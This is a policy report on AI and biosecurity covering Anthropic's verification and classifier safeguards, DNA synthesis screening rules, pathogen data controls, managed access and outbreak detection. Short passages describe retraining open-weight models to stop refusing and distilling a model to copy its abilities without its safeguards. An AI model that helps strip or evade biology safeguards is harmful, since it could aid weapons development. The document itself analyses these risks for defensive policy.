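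The programme gives approved users more permissive safeguards for biological work but does not remove all limits. Anthropic sets separate eligibility criteria for each of its verification programmes. Its usage policy states that being blocked does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules.

The September cases show a weakness in vetting. All the users were working scientists, and at least one had the backing of a credible institution. Confirming that someone was a virologist at a laboratory would not have shown the purpose of their research. Vetting would keep out impostors and amateurs much more reliably than it would identify a scientist in a covert state programme.

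Anthropic responds by looking at the institution as well as the person, and by keeping enough data to spot misuse after granting access. Excluding whole countries or military institutes would probably have stopped most of the September users, but it would also exclude many scientists doing ordinary work, which accounted for most of the research efforts in the company's 30-day search. A drawback of keeping records is that drug companies may not want an AI developer to store their unpublished research.

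Delay is another problem, as it was for the mpox researchers who needed AlphaFold 3. A verification programme could approve established laboratories before an emergency, but small or new ones may not think to apply until they need approval.

### Voluntary measures

Most of these measures are voluntary. On the day of the September disclosure, Gounder (2026) noted in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, with no legal guardrails in place. The Congressional Research Service confirms that Congress has not passed a law giving the federal government broad authority over AI, either in general or in biology. A company under commercial pressure could therefore weaken its thresholds, or a competitor could release an equally capable model with fewer protections, and one such model would be enough for someone seeking help to cause harm.

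On October 6, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. The voluntary accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight, and covers biosecurity among other risks. Panjabi objected that it leaves companies largely responsible for designing the safeguards and for deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to test models before release, so that the public does not have to depend on what companies choose to disclose.

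Others want the government to review AI models. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report growing calls for official safety standards to replace voluntary consultations between the companies and federal officials. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for severe national security risks.

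Anthropic agrees with its critics that safeguards should not be purely voluntary. In June 2026 it proposed that governments require leading developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a public agency. Its chief executive has also urged the UN Security Council to support a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that might burden smaller competitors, so the proposal is not necessarily a sacrifice for Anthropic.

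The best argument for voluntary measures is that companies can act faster than the government. Anthropic rewrote its biology filter within about two months of releasing Fable 5, while the White House missed its own deadline for a DNA screening policy by more than a year. Detailed rules about how a classifier should work would soon be out of date. A law could instead require a company to show an outside reviewer that its safeguards work, and leave the methods to its engineers.

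### Models that anyone can download

Even binding rules for companies like Anthropic would not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. People can run such a model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't see their conversations, ban them or make them use a classifier. If the scientists in the September cases had used an open-weight model privately, no company would have known.

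Open weights also have benefits. Laboratories can use downloaded models without sending confidential data to another company, and scientists can use them to avoid filters that their legitimate questions keep triggering. Stricter filters on commercial models may therefore push both harmless and harmful users towards models that nobody monitors.

Anthropic argues that some competitors use distillation, training one model on another's answers, to copy its models' abilities without their safeguards. It accuses seven Chinese AI developers of doing this secretly and on a large scale since February 2026. They include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have all published open-weight models. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological tasks even when the copied conversations contained little biology. The distilled model appears to gain general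 reasoning ability, which it can apply to other subjects. If so, a filter that blocks biology questions can't stop a competitor from acquiring some of the underlying ability.

Anthropic competes with these companies and wants governments to act against them, so its account needs independent confirmation. Whether or not the accusation is true, a developer that trained an equally capable model by itself and published the weights would create the same risk.

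Jason Kaelber, who researches bioengineering and how viruses move between species, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that the most important AI tools for biological design are not large language models. He concludes that stronger safeguards on leading general models "probably won't forestall biological threats" the way they might prevent cyberattacks.

This underestimates the role that general models now play. AI agents can run specialised tools for people who lack the training to use them, so a safeguard on the agent can still prevent amateurs from using those tools. The safeguard would matter much less to an expert, and its protection lasts only until an open-weight agent can do the same job.

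Safeguards on commercial models are therefore more likely to delay misuse than to prevent it permanently. A delay is valuable if governments use it to strengthen protections that work whichever AI model, if any, someone uses. For example, a DNA supplier can screen an order regardless of whether the customer planned it with Claude, an open-weight model or no AI.

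## Rules for screening DNA orders

A design on a computer has to be turned into physical material before it can infect or poison anyone. Many laboratories do this by ordering custom-made DNA from a company, which sees each order before shipping it and can stop a dangerous one. Synthesis screening means checking what a customer has ordered and who the customer is.

Screening was voluntary for most of its history. In November 2026, the White House adopted a policy that will require scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that meet government standards. Congress has not passed a law that covers everyone else.

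### Why governments focus on the purchase

Most official documents refer to DNA and the related molecule RNA as nucleic acids. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital sequence into a molecule that can multiply in a living system. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that AI now affects nearly every step in developing a biological weapon, but that synthesis is still the key point for intercepting misuse. Suppliers are also easier to supervise than AI users because there are hundreds of suppliers and many millions of AI users.

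Concern about these purchases predates the current AI tools. In 2002, scientists in New York showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic genetic material without starting from live virus. One of them called the work a warning about terrorism, according to a history by RAND researchers, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, for delivery to a London house.

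Screening can't cover every route to a dangerous agent. Epstein and colleagues note that, according to some biosecurity specialists, ordering short pieces of DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University similarly notes that altering an organism doesn't always require DNA made from scratch. The February warning covered both developing agents and altering them, so screening addresses only part of it. Screening would also do little to stop a government that can make its own DNA.

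### What suppliers check

A supplier compares the order with lists of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, which officials call sequences of concern. A human expert usually reviews any possible match. The supplier also checks that the customer is who they claim to be and, for a worrying order, that they have a legitimate use for it. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and alert the authorities. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists published research that found gaps in the sequence checks. Suppliers had already improved the checks by then.

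Sequence checks and customer checks each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A gene from a dangerous virus might be a routine purchase for a vaccine laboratory but alarming from a private individual, so a provider can't judge an order by its sequence alone. But customer checks, like AI companies' verification programmes, are better at confirming who someone is than what their research is for.

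The industry developed most of these practices itself. In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to check orders and customers. The Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

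### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tried to close that gap through research funding. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked for a screening framework, and OSTP announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. Scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Federally funded scientists buy a large share of the gene-length DNA sold in the United States, so suppliers would have a strong reason to comply.

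OSTP revised the framework that September after feedback from scientists and companies. The first version had treated any sequence unique to a regulated agent as a concern, while the final version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The change should reduce false alarms, but it requires someone to identify those genes.

The framework's main weakness was that suppliers attested to their own compliance. Biden's order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to develop specifications for screening, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop ways to test the screening. Neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

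The first requirements were due to take effect on April 26, 2025, and stricter ones in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days after the first date, Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of the work on human pathogens in the United States.

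The administration repeated its commitment in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for enforcement rather than voluntary promises. It also proposed that suppliers share information to help identify malicious customers, and that the government's AI testing centre evaluate advanced models for biological risks. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an April 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cites the plan as evidence that the administration considers screening a critical safeguard.

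The 90-day deadline passed in early August 2025 without a new policy. On its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) told researchers only that agencies would revise or replace the old policy. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues still described the way forward as uncertain. The delay overlapped with the White House's cuts to its biosecurity staff, but no public evidence establishes that the cuts caused the delay.

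The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. It takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must send orders above a minimum length to a NIST-verified screening service, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

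The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory. The 2024 framework covered their sale. The new policy generally requires the machines to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

An institution that breaks the rules might lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes these penalties in an analysis by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They welcome the policy because NIST will test suppliers and screening services instead of accepting their word.

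Government testing is an improvement on the 2024 framework and supports the White House's complaint that the earlier policy was inadequate. But Biden's order had also called for such testing, so the administration deserves credit mainly for completing the idea. It also hasn't guaranteed the money, since NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University is unsure that the agency will get enough to do a large amount of work in a short time.

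Endy still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening solid progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in Science. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, but finds some of its wording vague and expects a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers. Gronvall wanted more done about machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but doesn't require them to.

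The largest gap is the private market. Trump's 2025 order had aimed to cover research without federal funding, but the new policy only says that agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders. The terrorists in MI5's warning do not rely on federal grants, so the policy would affect them only if suppliers chose to apply the same checks to every customer, as Esvelt hopes they will. Companies that serve both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

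### The July 2026 research policy

The same executive order led to another policy with a similar purpose, which is easy to confuse with the November policy on where scientists may buy DNA. The White House issued this other policy in July 2026. It aims to stop high-risk research in the life sciences by governing which experiments scientists may do. A university virologist might need to comply with both policies, first when planning a study and then when ordering the materials.

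The research policy is mainly about dangerous "gain-of-function" work, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes a newspaper article in which Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, described the policy's three principles. They are that some research is too risky to pursue, that the risks of all biomedical research must be assessed and monitored, and that the government will hold scientists, institutions and funders accountable for reporting dangerous work.

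The policy covers AI-assisted work when scientists want to create or modify an agent based on computer work and the result would meet the definition of dangerous gain of function. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including building models that could design new agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as a country the government considers a threat. The restriction therefore applies at the same point as screening, when someone is about to turn a design into physical material, and a scientist could produce a worrying design without breaking the policy.

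Scientists had mixed opinions of it. Even some who favour tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would confuse people about which studies the government would support, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Neither policy puts much responsibility on companies that make AI tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design tools.

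### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

On January 29, 2026, about two weeks before the February warning, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to cover the whole American market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S.3741, would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic nucleic acids to people in the United States. It would also apply to those who make and sell synthesis machines there, including resellers. A foreign company with American customers would have to comply, even if those customers had no federal funding.

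The Secretary of Commerce would have one year to write the rules. Suppliers would have to screen orders against a government list of sequences of concern, giving priority to those that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They would also have to verify customers' identities and confirm that they had a legitimate purpose. The department would set up a system for suppliers to submit information about worrying orders without exposing customers' private data, so that it could catch suspicious patterns that no single company could see.

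The department would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals by having people try to get past their checks. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. NIST would develop the technical standards and evaluate the screening methods.

The Attorney General could sue suppliers that broke the rules or gave false information. A court could order them to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. These sums might matter much more to a small supplier than to a large one, for which losing approved status could be the greater threat.

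The bill's sponsors describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, OSTP would have to review the federal government's scattered biosecurity responsibilities and plan how to make them more effective, including by examining whether to put some of them under a single body. This responds to a problem former officials raised about the White House cuts, which is that no agency is responsible for biosecurity as a whole.

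| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S.3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Those of federally funded researchers | Those of federally funded researchers | Those of all customers in the United States |
| How the government checks suppliers | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST sets standards, verifies screening services and tests suppliers | Commerce Department audits and tests suppliers |
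| Main penalty | Tied to federal funding | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Damages of up to $500,000 or $750,000 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Replaced | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Not passed |

The bill has unusual support from the businesses it would regulate. Senator Tom Cotton's office lists the bill's backers as including the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, Ginkgo Bioworks, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of DNA companies also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, which helped organise the letter.

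Some of this support is self-interested. Large suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that made their cheaper rivals do the same. The rules would also reduce the harm people could do with AI companies' models, while another industry would pay most of the cost. These companies may still be right about screening, and those that run these checks every day know whether a mandate is practical. But their support is weaker evidence than it would be if they expected to lose money.

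S.3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress had still not passed it by mid-November. The House passed a narrower bill on screening standards in July, according to the tracking service BillTrack50. A separate House bill on synthesis security, H.R. 10197, was introduced in August. Bills that haven't become law expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants them to combine S.3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress. It also wants the law to apply to American suppliers' sales to customers abroad, which S.3741's definition doesn't clearly cover.

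### What screening costs

Suppliers have worried about the cost of screening from the beginning. Software can make the first comparison cheaply, but an expert has to investigate possible matches, many of which turn out to be harmless. The price of DNA has fallen steadily, so the expert's time takes up a growing share of what a company earns from each order.

In 2009, two of the largest suppliers proposed a faster, cheaper automated check with no human analysis. Critics said it would be less effective than what many companies already did, and the suppliers withdrew the idea within months. The episode supports the case for a legal minimum because it shows how competition could push companies towards weaker checks, although in this case criticism from others in the field was enough to stop them.

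Supporters of the bill argue that the burden is smaller than it looks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) said that many leading American companies already meet the bill's standards. Small suppliers can use free screening software from SecureDNA or from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. SecureDNA compares orders in encrypted form, so customers don't have to reveal commercial secrets. The bill would allow faster review for established institutions and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

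These arguments are convincing for the software, but even with free programs, companies must pay experts to investigate matches. A government list of dangerous sequences would help more, because each company wouldn't have to decide for itself what counts as suspicious. Suppliers asked for such a list in 2020, and both the November policy and the bill would provide one.

Mehta and Hopkins, who support mandatory screening, worry that the rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply. They suggest expanding the market for independent screening services, so that small suppliers could buy screening instead of building their own systems. This approach would work best if NIST published clear standards and had enough money to verify new services quickly.

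Screening creates delays and paperwork for scientists. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to be able to get genetic material cheaply and easily, since a supplier could otherwise look very secure simply by refusing too many orders.

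### Suppliers outside the United States

An American law can't directly control a company that sells only in other countries. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening systems that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it. In many places, though, the government doesn't require screening and suppliers lack the systems to do it. This is often because officials haven't considered the issue rather than because anyone opposes screening.

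Supporters reply that most large suppliers want American customers. The United States accounts for around 30–40% of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases, according to Mehta and Hopkins. A foreign company that adopted screening to sell there might also screen its other customers' orders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the industry consortium and say they screen orders.

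This argument assumes that foreign companies would use one system for all customers, but S.3741 wouldn't require them to use it for sales outside the US. The share of orders is also a poor measure of the share of risk, because ordinary scientists place almost all orders and someone planning harm would have a reason to avoid careful suppliers. The scientists in Anthropic's September cases worked in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and an American purchasing rule might not have affected them.

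Rules in other countries would help more. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt it in 2027. Britain has published guidance but doesn't enforce it, and a New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over a dispute about genetically modified organisms. Neither China nor India has a national screening policy.

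### Reliance on known sequences

A list can include only what people already know to be dangerous. AI tools might produce a harmful sequence that doesn't closely resemble anything on the list. Teran reports that analysts think S.3741 may rely too heavily on similarity to known sequences. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that policies based on lists could quickly become obsolete.

The bill partly addresses this. The Commerce Department would have to review the rules at least every two years and could quickly add newly discovered threats to the list. NIST would research models that predict what a sequence does, which might eventually let suppliers recognise a dangerous function in an unfamiliar design. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to go further and have NIST test screening services against AI-designed sequences.

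But predicting function is difficult. A 2010 National Academies study concluded that scientists couldn't reliably tell from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. The Academies' 2025 committee found that AI models still couldn't do this well for viruses. Screening services need much the same ability as someone designing a new pathogen, so this gap in knowledge currently limits both. Better predictions would help suppliers check orders, but might also help someone design a harmful agent.

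This makes the objection less serious for pandemics than for toxins, at least for now. If the committee was right about the limits of AI design, the pathogens an attacker could use to start a pandemic are more likely to be known ones, which lists detect best. Unfamiliar toxin sequences are a more immediate problem because AI tools can already design simple toxins.

A screening list that misses some new designs can still protect against many of the worst known agents. Gronvall supports screening as one necessary measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness in case a dangerous agent gets through.

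## Proposals on data, access, detection and response

Synthesis screening applies only when someone orders DNA. Other proposals would act earlier, by limiting access to sensitive data and powerful design tools, or later, by helping health authorities detect an outbreak and protect people from it. At the start of 2026, many of these ideas lacked detail. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers had done significant work to evaluate the risks of AI in biology but much less to develop practical ways of reducing them.

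Three American groups tried to fill that gap over the summer. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an update to its technology plan. In August, Harvard's Belfer Center published a strategy, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), and RAND published its own. All three thought the country would need several kinds of protection at once.

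### Blocking some attackers and deterring others

RAND's researchers described six kinds of attacker, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). They range from an individual or small group with few resources to a state that nearly matches American research in AI and the life sciences. A lone person with little training depends on other people for information and materials, so cutting off that supply may be enough to prevent an attack. A state programme can have its own scientists, laboratories and supplies. RAND concluded that other countries mostly can't block such a programme and have to deter it instead, by persuading its leaders that an attack would do them more harm than good.

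Deterrence suits states because other countries can retaliate against them and a contagious disease could spread back to their own people. A terrorist who expects to die has less reason to hold back. RAND gave groups driven by ideology as an example of attackers who are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

A well-funded ideological group may be the hardest case. RAND thought that well-funded groups, like states, could mostly get past restrictions. An ideological one might not fear retaliation either, so a government would have to rely more on detecting its preparations and limiting the damage.

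*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) sorts RAND's nine measures by purpose: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attacks. To detect misuse, RAND wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs. A company might see an odd series of questions and a supplier might see an odd order, but neither would be very concerned without knowing what the other had seen.

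Pooling might also help with a weakness in the original screening rules. Edward You, who worked on the 2010 guidance for the FBI, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the participants did much less to understand customers' intentions than to identify dangerous sequences. But pooling would mean sharing information about many people who have done nothing wrong.

RAND considered only catastrophes roughly ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic or larger. This leaves out toxin attacks, which the National Academies committee expected to cause local harm. Toxins were also the first agents that AI tools could help design, so RAND's strategy does not cover the part of the February warning best supported by technical evidence.

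### Restricting the most sensitive data

The National Academies committee thought a shortage of good data was one reason AI models could not design dangerous viruses. Scientists want to fill that gap for medical reasons, and some of them would like to protect a small part of the new data before publication. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal Science, addressed the subject. Michael Imperiale, who co-wrote the paper, had co-chaired the National Academies committee.

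Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from them:

| Level | What the data cover |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
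| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread and how ill they make people |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms |

Level 0 would have no restrictions, and controls would become stricter at each higher level. An organisation holding the data could check users' identities, limit how much they download and keep secure records of who used what. For the most sensitive data, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer where the data would stay, and only results that had passed a check could leave. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay there.

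Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. But these systems have not handled large AI training runs, which might require special computing clusters.

There is some evidence that restricting data would work. When the developers of two biological models left out certain viral data, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But leaving data out of one model doesn't stop other people from using that data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced.

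*Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites experts who doubt that withholding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their higher levels are based on the assumption that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do, but several existing models make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from sequences, the levels would need revision.

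The other main objection comes from supporters of open science. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for preventing, detecting and responding to epidemics. Scientists shared millions of coronavirus sequences during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a slow approval process could have delayed work on vaccines and new variants. Such a process might be especially hard on small laboratories that lack well-known partners to vouch for them.

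Supporters have tried to limit that drawback by applying the controls only to new data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thinks trying to remove public data from the internet would probably fail and could harm public health work. Most of the data for training future biological models don't exist yet, so there is still time to decide how to store them. It remains unclear whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover other biological data as well.

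Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help scientists when they most need the data, but officials could not get the data back from the open internet after the outbreak ended.

Controls might even help some researchers. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* notes that biological data are difficult to standardise, and a well-run secure database could give scientists cleaner data. Developers might also feel safer publishing their models if the data that could make those models dangerous were harder to get.

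Governments, research funders and the organisations that hold data would have to run the system. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a federal office to oversee it and AI developers to disclose more about their biological training data. The five levels were still a proposal that summer. Axios reported in February that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework, but they had endorsed the principle of data controls, not the levels, which a smaller group proposed. In August, Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's strategy, told Owens that biological data were still "freely out there and open". The White House's November policy covers orders for DNA, not access to data.

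### Managed access to biological design tools

Managed access means offering a tool only to vetted users, or only through a service the developer controls. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this with some of their models. The reason is slightly different for specialised biological tools, because a model trained on DNA or proteins can't recognise what a user intends and refuse a suspicious request, as a chatbot can. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that controls outside the model must therefore provide most of the protection.

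The Nuclear Threat Initiative published a framework for managed access in early 2026, with recommendations for funders, developers and governments. Some tools would remain open to everyone, but only responsible researchers could use the most powerful ones. Those researchers would have access under arrangements that make the security features hard to remove. Yassif wrote that the next steps were to define the risk levels and build a platform to demonstrate the idea. Without defined levels, a university releasing a new tool can't tell which rules should apply to it. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is also working on managed access.

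Guerra told Owens that drug companies already keep many of their tools and data private, and was more concerned about open-source tools from universities and research institutes. Academic scientists publish their software so that others can check and improve it, and they may lack the money or staff to vet users and run a controlled service. Access rules can also delay urgent work, as they did with AlphaFold 3.

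Managed access can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, which is a serious limit because most of the biological tools that Webster and colleagues rated as having high potential for misuse were fully open source. *The time window before biological AI spreads* focuses instead on the period before a powerful new model becomes widely available. Evaluators could use that time to test the model and consider what it might do with more data, since a model that seems safe on release could become more capable when someone trains it further on a private dataset.

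Controls on specialised tools may also cover less of the problem as general models improve. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company doesn't make this ability generally available in its most capable model. But a vetting system that covered only specialised software would miss a general model that could do similar work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends safeguards for the whole system when an AI agent connects to biological databases, software or laboratory equipment.

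Developers have little commercial reason to accept these costs. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose requiring biological safety tests for high-risk AI systems and rewarding developers who go through independent audits. The rewards could include tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. Managed access to specialised tools is still largely voluntary, and the November screening policy does little to change that.

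Even a strict system would mainly stop amateurs and small groups. A state with good scientists could build its own tools or train a published model on its own data.

### Detecting outbreaks and tracing their source

Some attackers could get past every restriction, so all three strategies include earlier detection. Sewage contains genetic material from many infected people, including some who never see a doctor. Laboratories can test it for particular pathogens or use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Metagenomic sequencing can reveal an organism nobody was looking for, which would help if an attacker used a new design. Air samples from crowded places can provide similar information, and sequencing patient samples shows how a known pathogen is changing.

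Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to specify how much of the country the monitoring must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. They also propose a dedicated biosecurity team at the Department of Health and Human Services and long-term contracts for sequencing companies. A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would provide multiyear funding, with automatic increases in an emergency and matching grants for state and local governments. The Belfer strategy argues that COVID-19 showed that public health systems were built to record and react to cases, not to provide early warning.

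The cost would continue even in years without a major outbreak, when politicians have less reason to pay it. More monitoring would also produce more unclear signals. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, described one from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of an emergency. The team compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unexpected rise, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president.

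The team could reach that answer because it had older data to compare against. A new monitoring network would need several years of ordinary results before analysts could recognise an unusual one. It also could not detect a disease until someone had released it or people had begun to fall ill.

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to turn FELIX, an intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. It would have a reference library of the signs that different laboratories leave in their work, and tools for recognising organisms designed by AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also wants biological design tools to add watermarks, hidden marks that identify a sequence as AI-generated, though these would help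 only if the attacker had used a tool that added them.

*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues that early detection and attribution together would discourage attacks, because attackers would expect authorities to identify the outbreak, trace it and contain it. The argument is more convincing for governments than for people who want credit for an attack or don't expect to survive it. But governments might doubt that anyone could prove their guilt. US intelligence agencies, for example, could not agree on the origin of COVID-19. A mistaken accusation could also lead to retaliation against an innocent country.

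Parts of this system already exist, including some wastewater monitoring. The nationwide network, the trust fund and the permanent attribution service were still recommendations in August 2026.

### Faster vaccines, treatments and protection

Better medical preparation, including faster vaccines, would be useful whether an outbreak came from an AI-assisted attack, a laboratory accident or an animal, so there is good reason to want it even if the February warning was exaggerated. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths and cost the world economy an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. They also cite an estimate that mammals and birds carry 1.7 million undiscovered viruses.

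One method is to make prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause epidemics, then adapt them when a related virus appears. Earlier research on a related virus helped COVID-19 vaccine developers in a similar way. Masks and other protective equipment can help sooner, because health workers can use them before anyone has identified the pathogen.

New medicines also need human trials. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major hospitals to keep trial teams and contracts ready, and want a national authority that could start trials quickly in an emergency. They also propose a reserve of companies that would commit some of their research, computing and manufacturing capacity to the government in a crisis. The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines agree to provide aircraft to the military when it needs them.

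The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense puts more emphasis on AI. It wants investment in diagnosis, treatment and AI that can quickly review thousands of studies. Before an emergency, government scientists would need secure access to leading models, good data and people trained in both AI and biodefence. The commission also wants companies and agencies to share information, because companies need to know about biological threats to build useful safeguards, and agencies need access to commercial models to understand what those models can do.

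These measures would probably be the most expensive of the four proposals. Much of the capacity would sit idle between emergencies, and a vaccine may still take months to develop and manufacture. American drug production also depends on ingredients from China, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want subsidies and other support to move more production to the United States. These measures would do little for people already poisoned by a toxin.

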